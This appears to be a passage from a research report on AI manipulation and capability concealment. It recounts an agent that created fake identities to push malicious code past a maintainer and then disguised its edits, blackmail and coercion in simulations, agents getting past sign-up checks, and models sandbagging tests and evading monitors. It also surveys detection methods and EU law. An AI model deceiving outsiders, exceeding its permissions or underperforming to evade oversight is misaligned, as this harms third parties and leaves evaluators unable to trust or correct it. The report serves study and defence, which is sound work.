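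UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs.

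In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Anyone can propose changes to such a project, but its maintainers decide which to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it also passed the problem off as an "honest mistake" and, while appearing to fix it, tried to add malicious code again.

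The maintainer did not approve the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The incident therefore involved process harm but, as far as anyone knows, no outcome harm. The institute warns that the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases, and that people's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. UK AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, and accepts that its own test contributed. Some runs had faulty instructions that seemed to leave no permitted solution, and the agents were not explicitly told to avoid manipulating people online. But the bad behaviour also occurred in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies", which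 puts the responsibility on the testers. That is fair regarding the internet access, but it does not explain why the agent used the access to invent people. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Whether the agent knew that its target was real

Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", so perhaps it mistook the maintainer for a character in the exercise. That mistake would be easier to understand in four other incidents Anthropic investigated, where Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access.

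*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this explanation by replaying the incident. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the internet, so that nobody could be harmed.

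With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25. Yet when they asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. A lack of information therefore cannot explain most of its behaviour. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The sixth, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Only three models clearly showed this gap between their answers and their actions when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, so the result depends partly on the question.

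Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons to think that the maintainer was simulated. It took signs that he used an AI coding assistant as evidence that he was an AI himself, although many human programmers use one. It also argued that a proper exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so he could not be a stranger. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks, though they could not confirm this without access to the training data.

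The researchers also ran eight models through 100 other simulated cybersecurity exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its written reasoning for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (%) | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical barriers |
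| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it could not find a way to succeed. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs its reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting were fabricated. The table measures attacks with code, but manipulation can start well before such an attack. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27 percent of its runs but influenced a human reviewer in only 6 percent, perhaps because it often ran out of space before the exercise ended.

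### Blackmail and the boundary with coercion

Agents can also pressure people with threats. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues) describes simulations from the previous year in which models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. The target was a user, so these tests do not fit this category neatly, but an agent could threaten an outsider in the same way.

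Suppose an agent that handles a company's email learns that an outside contractor is about to replace it, and that he is hiding an affair. If it threatens to tell his wife unless he delays the work, this looks like coercion, because the threat leaves him no acceptable option even if he understands his situation clearly. If the agent is bluffing and has no evidence of an affair, it is also deceiving him. If it merely writes that it would be "so sad if your family were hurt by all this", he might not be sure that this is a threat. On the view that manipulation is pressure stronger than persuasion but weaker than coercion, whether this message is manipulative depends on how hard it would be for a reasonable person in his place to refuse.

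A real case is closer to the boundary between coercion and manipulation. A maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Lynch and colleagues describe this as an attempt to coerce him. But he could still refuse, with some damage to his reputation, and an attack on his character gave him no reason to think the code was any better. It could therefore also count as manipulation by pressure. The fake accounts in the UK AISI incident fall on the manipulation side of the boundary, since they left the maintainer free to refuse and targeted his beliefs about who supported the change.

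The difference affects which remedy is likely to help. Exposing the fake accounts would remove most of their influence, but explaining a blackmail threat to its victim would not weaken it. Restricting what private information an agent can read, and who it can send that information to, would be more useful against blackmail.

Lynch and colleagues write that Anthropic has reported substantial progress in reducing the blackmail seen in earlier tests, including in successive Claude models. Their own simulations in 2026 found other failures, such as agents that secretly altered code or coached people to disclose confidential information. They were searching for such failures, so the results show that these can happen but don't measure how often they do.

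### Why remedies aimed at users miss the target

Warning the man that his agent may be manipulative would not help the receptionist. An interface like DISARM would show its labels to him, but she would see only the messages in her inbox. The man could stop the agent if he knew what it was doing, but he has little reason to check and some reason not to. Even UK AISI, which set the task and evaluates risky models as part of its work, discovered the incident from unusual data leaving its systems.

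Changing how developers use the user's feedback would not help much either. In a causal influence diagram, a path runs from the agent's messages, through the receptionist's decision, to the appointment and then to the user's approval, so the agent has an incentive to control her decision. A developer could ignore the user's rating and reward the agent automatically for securing the appointment, but the path would still pass through the receptionist. Asking the user for his rating a year later might help with flattery, but it would not help here because he would still be glad that his mother saw the doctor early. The people left worse off are the receptionist and the patient who had to wait, and neither of them rates the agent.

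### Training models to be honest with outsiders

Developers could change the incentive most directly by penalising deception of outsiders even when the task succeeds and the user is happy. They could put a model through long simulated tasks in which an outsider is an obstacle to the task, then have a judge score how the model treated that person. The replays suggest that training a model to answer ethical questions well is not enough, since Mythos 5 often gave the right answer and attacked anyway.

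The rule should also apply whether or not the outsider seems real. A model trained only to avoid deceiving real people can get around the rule by reasoning that the people it deals with are simulated. But some legitimate security exercises involve deceiving simulated staff, so testers would have to authorise the deception explicitly and name the targets.

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training contributed, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test. The newer models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of its runs. The improvement is encouraging, but it is not yet good evidence of how these models treat strangers in ordinary use.

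### Limiting accounts and identities

An operator can give an agent one account under a fixed name and block it from opening others. In the clinic example, the agent could still have written to the receptionist, but it could not have posed as a sister and a neighbour. Three independent reports that a patient is getting worse are much better evidence than three messages from one agent, and the limit would have stopped the agent from passing off its messages as independent reports.

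The simulated exercises suggest that barriers of this kind work, since practical obstacles were the main reason Mythos 5 gave for not completing attacks. In one run it could not get an email account. But an agent that stops only because it is blocked may look for a way around the barrier. XenoSpectrum reports that during the incident Mythos 5 got past the sign-up checks of GitHub, which hosted the project. The operator should therefore enforce the limit from outside the model. This matches the principle in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The institute is tightening its control of internet access and adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

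An agent with a single account could still lie to the receptionist under its own name or publish an attack on her.

### Human approval before contact

Requiring a person to approve messages to outsiders could stop lies, guilt trips and threats if that person reads the messages and cares about the recipients. Lynch and colleagues describe a simulation in which the user did not care about the recipients. A founder who was closing his company told GPT-5.5 to send 11 investors a final notice based on a figure of $180,000. The company's files showed a $35,000 payment to the founder, and its lawyer had not approved the figure. GPT-5.5 sent the notices, and when an investor questioned the amount, it drafted a friendly reply that left out the payment. The founder had asked for all of this, so requiring his approval would not have protected the investors. In another run, GPT-5.5 warned the investors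 against his wishes, and the requirement would have blocked that warning.

The approver should therefore be someone with a responsibility to outsiders, such as a member of the operator's staff. They should also judge the message and its recipient for themselves instead of relying on the agent's explanation, which could mislead a busy person. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct because the model's invalid reasoning made it look acceptable.

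Human approval is most useful before an agent's first message to someone. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of the findings, recognising the harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. Checking every message would be impractical for an agent that sends hundreds a day, because people who have to approve that many soon stop reading them. An operator could require approval only before an agent contacts a new person or uses a new identity.

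### Disclosing that the sender is an AI

If every message from an agent carried a label, the receptionist would know that no sister or neighbour had written to her. The label would have to identify the agent and whoever it was acting for, because three messages marked only "sent by an AI" could still appear to come from three families. It would also give her someone to complain to, and her complaints would provide some of the feedback missing from training.

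The agent cannot be relied on to add the label. An agent that invents a neighbour is unlikely to disclose that the neighbour is an AI, just as the models in the romance-scam research denied being bots. The email service or platform would have to add the label, but it can do so only for accounts it knows belong to agents, so disclosure depends on the limits on accounts.

Even if the AI agent were reliably labeled as an AI, the receptionist would not know whether the mother was getting worse. She might discount the claim because it came from a machine, but she would still have to phone the family to find out.

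## Concealing capabilities from evaluators

Suppose a developer has promised stricter safeguards for any model that solves at least 50 of 100 exercises in finding software security flaws. A new model could solve 80, but it deliberately gets half of those wrong and scores 40. A program marks the answers, and the developer releases the model with the ordinary safeguards.

This is capability concealment, or sandbagging. The model sent no misleading message, and the program counted the correct answers accurately, but the developer still has a false belief about what the model can do.

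Concealment and manipulation through conversation differ on four points:

| | Manipulation through conversation | Capability concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A person's beliefs, feelings, wants or choices | An assessment of the model |
| What is hidden | A fact, a motive or a sponsor, and sometimes nothing | An ability |
| Means | Messages and visible actions | Withheld performance |
| Evidence | What the system communicated and how people responded | A gap between shown and available ability |

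The gap is hard to establish because the evaluator sees the 40 but not the 80. It can also have innocent explanations, such as misunderstood instructions or uneven abilities. *AI Deception* gives the example of a model that shows on a benchmark that it understands a concept, then fails to apply it in a simpler task. This inconsistency counts as deception only if it misleads people in a way that systematically benefits the model.

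*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes two further ways a gap can arise between what a model can do and what tests show. A developer may try to remove a dangerous ability but only suppress it, or a dishonest developer may train a model to fail safety tests. In the first case, nobody meant to hide anything, but the test result is just as misleading.

### The argument for a separate category

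The case for treating concealment separately has three premises:

1. Manipulation works on a person's judgement through what a system says or visibly does to them.
2. Concealment can distort an automated test when no person is present.
3. A remedy has to act on the mechanism that does the harm.

If these are right, a remedy for one problem will not generally solve the other.

An obvious objection is that both are deception and differ only in their audience. Shi and colleagues group sandbagging with boasting about abilities, and treat evaluators as one audience among several. *AI Deception* puts it in the same class as bluffing and sycophancy, because all three use outward behaviour to create a false impression. Under that survey's definition, a model deceives when its signal gives a receiver a belief that differs from the model's own, and the receiver acts on that belief in a way that benefits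 the model. The security test fits this definition well, because the wrong answers are the signal, the developer concludes from them that the model is weak at finding flaws, and the model escapes the stricter safeguards. The survey also allows the receiver to be an evaluation system, so the test fits even though a program marked the answers.

This objection is largely correct. Concealment is a kind of deception, and anyone who regards all deception as manipulation, as Akbulut and colleagues do, could call it manipulation too. It does not help much to reply that the developer reasoned soundly from bad evidence, because many people who believe a lie do the same.

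Correcting a false impression of a model's abilities requires different methods from correcting an ordinary false claim. If a chatbot says that a trial brought 20 percent more visitors to the shops, a fact-checker can look up the council's figures. If a model deliberately finds fewer security flaws than it could, no record shows how many it could have found, so the evaluator has to get the model to find them or find traces of the ability inside it.

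Shi and colleagues agree that different kinds of deception need different remedies, but they distinguish deception that is a side effect of training from deception that serves a goal, rather than dividing it by audience. By their reasoning, lying to users and failing tests share a root cause when both serve a goal, and removing the goal would help with both. The argument for separating remedies by audience is therefore stronger for remedies that detect or correct the problem than for those that change the model's goals.

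### Three borderline cases

A traveller asks a ticket seller's assistant to compare prices on rival websites. It replies that it can't open other sites, although it can. This case belongs with false information, even though the assistant hid an ability and an evaluator could expose the lie by giving it different instructions and watching it succeed. The assistant deceived a customer by telling him something false, and telling him the truth would have repaired the damage.

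The model in the security test could instead solve all 80 exercises it is able to, then tell the person marking them that half of its solutions were lucky guesses and should not count. If she lowers the score to 40, the developer ends up with the same wrong number as before, but this time through manipulation, because the model showed its full ability and then persuaded the evaluator to discount it. Drawing out more ability would therefore add nothing. Having someone else mark the answers without reading the model's comments would help, as would rerunning the exercises to see whether the model solves them again.

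The remaining case is a model that underperforms on a test of manipulation. Suppose evaluators tell it to change volunteers' minds, as in the DeepMind experiments, and it deliberately argues too weakly to persuade any of them. The model has concealed an ability from the evaluators, but it has not manipulated the volunteers.

This verdict depends on what the test measures. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, separates tests of capability from tests of propensity. A model that argues badly in a test of its efficacy has withheld performance, whereas one that avoids guilt trips because it recognises a propensity test has behaved well under observation. *Propensities Please* (2026) draws a similar contrast. In most tests of misconduct, a model that wants to avoid getting caught chooses the good action, whereas in sandbagging the poor performance is itself the misconduct. The score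 is too low in both cases, but evaluators need to look for different things.

### Other meanings of "sandbagging"

In CogManip, Yue and colleagues measure "Strategic Sandbagging", in which an assistant pretends to be neutral while steering its user. This is manipulation because it targets a user and works through conversation.

When the researchers instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and for encouraging dependence each fell by more than a point, but its score for Strategic Sandbagging rose. They suggest that the score rose because the model was expressing itself more cautiously. The benchmark does not measure whether a model hides its abilities, though a reader who took "sandbagging" in its usual sense might conclude that the instruction had made the model do so.

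*AI Deception* mostly uses "sandbagging" in its usual sense of deliberately underperforming on a test, but also applies it to models that give weaker answers to users who seem less educated. An evaluator could look for this by sending the same question as users with different backgrounds, which resembles how concealment from evaluators is detected, although the victim here is a user. The model may, however, only be simplifying its answer for someone it expects to find the full version difficult.

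### Early experiments

Much of the research dates from 2024. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Because the password reveals the model's true ability, researchers can use these models to check whether a detection method gives the right answer.

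In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice and Kreer (2024) added random noise to models' weights, the numbers learned in training. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but it sometimes improved the scores of sandbagging models, probably because it disrupted the mechanism for underperforming while leaving much of the models' ability intact. Tice and Kreer described this improvement as a reliable signal of sandbagging across models of different designs and sizes.

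In the same year, Anthropic published tests of four kinds of sabotage. One measured whether a model could steer people towards bad decisions without arousing suspicion, and another whether it could hide its abilities during testing, known as sandbagging. Anthropic thus treated the two as separate skills.

### An auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, used a game between two teams to test methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The red team prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and the blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. Two of them underperformed on at least one test unless given a password, which had to raise their scores by at least 10 percentage points. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give any of the five odd habits, such as switching languages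 or overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes (classifiers applied to a model's internal activity). It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labeling all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers written by a stronger model. This exposed the sandbagger it had missed, but it still got only two of the five right, which is worse than guessing.

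The locked models were hard to catch because the red team had trained them to copy a weaker model's actual answers. A good imitation makes the mistakes a weaker model would make, so its transcripts look ordinary, while a model that only follows an instruction to do badly may make odd mistakes. Reading transcripts and trying different prompts had mostly worked in an easier practice game.

Although the blue team lost, training on a single correct demonstration from the test itself restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Training on other tests, or training the models not to refuse requests, did not.

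The experiment was limited to ten models, including those in the practice game, and one blue team. The red team built the underperformance directly into the models, so they had no reasoning about sandbagging for anyone to read. A model that reasons its way to underperforming might reveal that it is sandbagging, or it might adapt to attempts to expose it. Taylor and colleagues also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals.

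### Sandbagging without a password

Evidence that models sandbag strategically comes from tests that give them a motive to underperform. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* (Apollo Research, 2025) found that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid having its abilities removed, because it needed them for a long-term goal. It was deceptive less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Goals in the instructions strongly affected deception, so these results show what a model may do when given a goal to protect, but are weak evidence of how often it would sandbag otherwise.

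OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors designed to catch sandbagging missed it when OpenAI instructed its new model to underperform covertly. OpenAI explains that a model's actions alone can't show whether it was unwilling or unable to do better, because the poor work may look the same in either case. Monitors therefore also read the model's written reasoning, where it might mention a plan to fail.

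GPT-6 Astra has much more control over its written reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI gave models instructions for writing their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In one case, OpenAI told Astra not to think about the question in its reasoning, and Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

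According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, a researcher at the company, said he was very worried that Astra was already underperforming on safety tasks it didn't like. The published experiments do not show this, since Astra was following instructions to evade the monitors. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. But this is only modestly reassuring about sandbagging, because getting an answer wrong may take very little reasoning.

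### Training that draws out ability

The most successful remedy so far is to train the model on correctly solved examples of the test tasks. A little training may be enough to bring out an ability the model is withholding, but one example should not normally teach a model to find security flaws if it could not already do so.

Harmless models sometimes improve with this training too. Suppose two models each score 40 on the security test, and after training on one demonstration, one scores 80 and the other 55. The first may have been sandbagging, and the second may have misunderstood how to present its answers. The increases alone do not prove either explanation, so they are not enough to accuse a model of deception. A developer can still use the new scores to choose safeguards, because 80 and 55 are better estimates of what the models can do than 40. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend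 that developers use this training now to remove possible sandbagging, and treat reliable detection as a longer-term goal.

Whether training recovers a hidden ability depends partly on the kind of training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones, largely recovered the abilities of Greenblatt's password-locked models. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models specially trained to underperform could resist reinforcement learning, but that supervised training on correct examples quickly recovered the hidden ability.

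Someone also has to supply the correct examples. This is easy for a test with an answer key, but harder for open-ended work, and harder still if no person or other model can do the task. An outside evaluator would need the company's permission to train the model, which it may not grant.

### Comparing conditions

An evaluator can also give a model the same task under different conditions. *Propensities Please* uses ordinary data-analysis questions, each preceded by a note presenting it as part of a fictional test of dangerous abilities. According to the note, models that can answer such questions count as able to falsify research results. If a model does worse when it believes the note, the cause is reduced effort, since the questions are no harder.

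The comparison works only if the model believes what the evaluator tells it. A model that suspects the note is fake has no reason to do badly, so it would look innocent. The researchers therefore trained the model on invented documents that supported the claim and checked whether its performance dropped. A drop shows that the model is inclined to sandbag when it thinks it is taking such a test, but not that it sandbagged on any particular past test.

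Patterns in the wrong answers can be another clue. On a multiple-choice test, a model that can identify the right answers and avoids them all will score below chance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) followed up a pilot study that had looked for below-chance scores in small models but had not established them. When told to underperform in the pilot, Llama-3-8B instead favoured certain positions on the list, choosing the fifth or sixth option 57.9 percent of the time. This position bias is easy to spot, but a more capable model could spread its wrong answers evenly or imitate a weaker model's mistakes, as the models in the auditing game did.

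Noise injection compares the normal model with a copy slightly damaged by added noise, and the comparison does not depend on what the model believes about the test. Taylor and colleagues tried a similar method, fuzzing, after their game and found it promising. By then they knew which models were sandbagging, so this is weaker evidence than a success during the game would have been.

### Internal detectors

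Probes could in principle show whether a model that fails an exercise is unable to solve it or is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging), but their record is uneven. Natarajan and colleagues report that a probe built by earlier researchers scored above 0.96 on a sandbagging dataset, where 0.5 is chance. In their own experiments with Gemma 2 9B, a generic probe scored only 0.518, and the best of their probes for specific kinds of deception scored 0.657. The specific probes that did well were trained on instructions about concealment.

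Probes trained on examples from the same dataset they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the study's ten datasets. This suggests that the model's internal activity usually contains the information a detector needs, and that the difficulty is in knowing what to look for. However, an evaluator who already had labelled examples of a model's sandbagging would have little need for a detector. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also notes that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

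In the auditing game, probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models and worked better than reading transcripts. But double negatives triggered the probes in harmless models, and the blue team found the readings hard to interpret and trust.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, tried to switch sandbagging off rather than only detect it. They induced the behaviour in three small open models using four methods, including prompting and fine-tuning. In their account, the network's early layers encode an intention to sandbag along a single direction in the internal activity, and a later layer uses it to determine the answer. Resetting the activity along that direction to its honest value between these two points restored the models' full ability.

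This is a more direct test than a probe because it changes the suspected cause and measures the effect on the score. But the researchers knew that their models were sandbagging and could observe both honest and dishonest behaviour. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would first have to find an honest value to copy. A large model that sandbags for its own reasons also might not store the intention as neatly.

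### Why these remedies do not help a manipulated user

None of these remedies would have directly helped the retired man whose animal shelter's chatbot asked whether to tell the staff he was leaving, because the chatbot was not hiding an ability from him. Training could show that it could guilt-trip people even more effectively, and a comparison could show that it behaved better during tests. Its message would still make him feel guilty unless the developer used those findings to change the chatbot or decided not to release it.

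Remedies for manipulation don't help against concealment either. A label that discloses a chatbot's sponsor, or a rule that it must say goodbye when the user does, doesn't help evaluators learn how many security flaws it can find.

The methods for detecting concealment from evaluators and deception of users overlap. Probes can look for lies to users as well as for sandbagging, and an auditor can vary who pays the commission on a boiler much as *Propensities Please* varies what a model believes about a test. But the specific tools don't carry over. A probe for concealment may miss a lie told under pressure, and a comparison that changes the test label will not reveal a commission.

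### Trusting a low manipulation score

Two models could both score 10 out of 150 on CogManip, one because it rarely manipulates people and the other because it detected the test and manipulated less than it otherwise would. Only the first is safe to deploy, but their scores don't distinguish them.

A model could quite easily recognise CogManip as a test. The assistant's instructions include a section headed "Your Hidden KPI" (a performance target) and another listing the user's vulnerabilities, which few real operators would write so openly. The judge also reads the model's private reasoning, so a model that kept manipulative plans out of that reasoning could lower its score without treating the user any better. Nothing in Yue and colleagues' results suggests that GPT-5.4 got its low score this way, but GPT-6 Astra's control over its reasoning makes the possibility harder to dismiss for newer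 models.

Apollo Research faced this problem when it tested Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that the task might be a test in 41.1 percent of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. Because Astra so often suspected a test and Apollo had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence either way.

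Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests more like ordinary use. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of them. Astra took 53 percent fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57 percent fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned an evaluation, so the improvement did not depend on those tasks. Evaluators could check a low manipulation score in the same way, by replaying real requests for advice and seeing whether the score stays low when the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. This would make the score more convincing, although a model may notice a test without writing it down.

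Tests of efficacy also need evaluators to draw out the model's ability, because even a model that isn't sandbagging may be less persuasive in a test than it could be. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive conditions moved opinions much further than the average one, so testing only an average version would have underestimated the risk. The remedy that worked in the auditing game is hard to apply to persuasion because there is no set of correct answers for changing a stranger's mind. An evaluator would have to train a copy of the model on successful persuasion and then try it on volunteers, deliberately making a more persuasive system and exposing people to it. This would show how persuasive the model can be, but the evaluator would still need the replayed conversations to learn how often the released version tries to persuade people.

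## What laws and developers' policies prohibit

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems, but only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Consumer law covers many milder cases, and voluntary codes and developers' own policies cover some of the rest.

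The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* is the most detailed guide to the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

### The EU ban, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) applies only when four conditions hold together:

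- A company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect. They must appreciably weaken the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
- The result is significant harm to that person or someone else, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

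There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

Subliminal techniques, such as flashing an image too briefly to notice, work below conscious awareness. They matter little for chatbots, which mostly influence people through words they can read.

The European Commission reads the ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques as covering those that a system picked up from its training data, or learned because they earned approval from the people rating it, even if nobody intended the manipulation. The ban therefore avoids the dispute over whether machines have intentions, and it could cover a chatbot that learned flattery from user feedback. It can also cover an open guilt trip, since people may recognise an influence and still be unable to resist it. However, the Commission exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken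 suitable precautions against likely significant harm.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, with or without intent. The Commission mostly doesn't count hallucinations as deceptive techniques, as long as the company warns users about them, builds in safeguards and keeps the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. A developer could probably rely on this exclusion if its general chatbot lacked the facts and generated a false claim that a supplement had strong clinical evidence, but probably not if a health assistant generated the same claim.

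The law is less clear about true statements that mislead. The Commission suggests borrowing from EU consumer law, under which accurate information can count as misleading if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. Under that approach, a chatbot that reported only the summer rise in visitors to a car-free street could be using a deceptive technique.

The harm condition excludes far more cases than the other conditions. It covers serious damage to people's health, mental wellbeing or finances, and authorities should consider how severe and lasting the damage is and how vulnerable the victims are. The number of victims counts too, but the Commission writes that the effect on each individual should always be significant. Manipulation that cost a million people €20 each would probably not meet the condition. Nor would a chatbot misleading a woman into voting for the car-free street,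 because a changed vote does not damage her health or finances. The Commission mentions broader harm to society, but mainly as something that can accompany harm to individuals.

### Which vulnerabilities count

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but authorities do not have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or show that the system appreciably weakened the victim's ability to decide. The law assumes that these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

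The European Commission's examples include a toy that rewards children for increasingly dangerous challenges and an algorithm that advertises predatory loans in poor postcodes. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can also count as a specific economic situation.

Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, because anyone can be lonely. This is a significant gap, since romance scammers look for lonely people and prefer those with money. If a system manipulated a lonely, well-off man of 45, the authorities would have to use Article 5(1)(a) and show that the system used a banned technique. If he were 80, they might also be able to use Article 5(1)(b), but only if the system had exploited limitations that came with his age.

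### A companion app that pleads with users to stay

Suppose a companion app answers every goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" The plea could well count as a purposefully manipulative technique, particularly if the developer kept it because it made people stay. It is more doubtful that the plea appreciably weakens anyone's ability to decide. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a plea like this kept people only about 26 seconds longer than a neutral reply did. Such a short delay is not significant harm, so a single plea of this kind is almost certainly legal under Article 5.

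The ban could apply to such goodbyes if they continue for months. The European Commission says that psychological harm can build up over time, and that the ban can apply before the harm has occurred. Its example of a banned system is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages behaviour like addiction, with a risk of suicide or violence. By contrast, it considers an app legal if human-like features make people use it more but are not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The same plea could therefore be illegal in one app and legal in another, depending on how the rest of the app affects users.

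*Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that the ban is unlikely to prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots, because each conversation can seem insignificant. The Commission's remarks about cumulative harm partly answer this objection, but it would still be hard to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. A company is not responsible for harm caused by outside events it could not reasonably foresee or control, such as a bereavement, and people who turn to a companion chatbot for comfort have often been through such an event. The Act separately requires that users be told they are talking to an AI, but this would not help much, since users of companion apps already know.

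Consumer law is a better fit because it does not require significant harm. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The proposal also counts continuing to use a service as a consumer decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026). A plea that keeps someone in a conversation could therefore break the rules even if they buy nothing.

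A leaked draft listed ten banned designs, according to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, an Italian news report. One was constantly pressing people to change a choice they had already made, which describes the plea fairly well. The draft also had specific provisions for chatbots that simulate personal relationships. The "one more thing" reply, which in the experiment kept people longest, is harder to match to the list. Regulators would have to use the general ban and show that the reply was manipulative.

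The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the proposal before it becomes law, and companies would then have 12 months to comply.

### A hidden commission

Suppose the home-repair assistant that earns a secret commission on boiler A operates in the EU, and the buyer might have chosen boiler B if she had known about the payment. Hiding the commission looks like a deceptive technique that affects a decision, but both boilers suit her house, so she suffers little or no harm and Article 5 does not apply. If the assistant had instead steered her into a fraudulent investment that cost her her savings, the same concealment could have been illegal under the Act.

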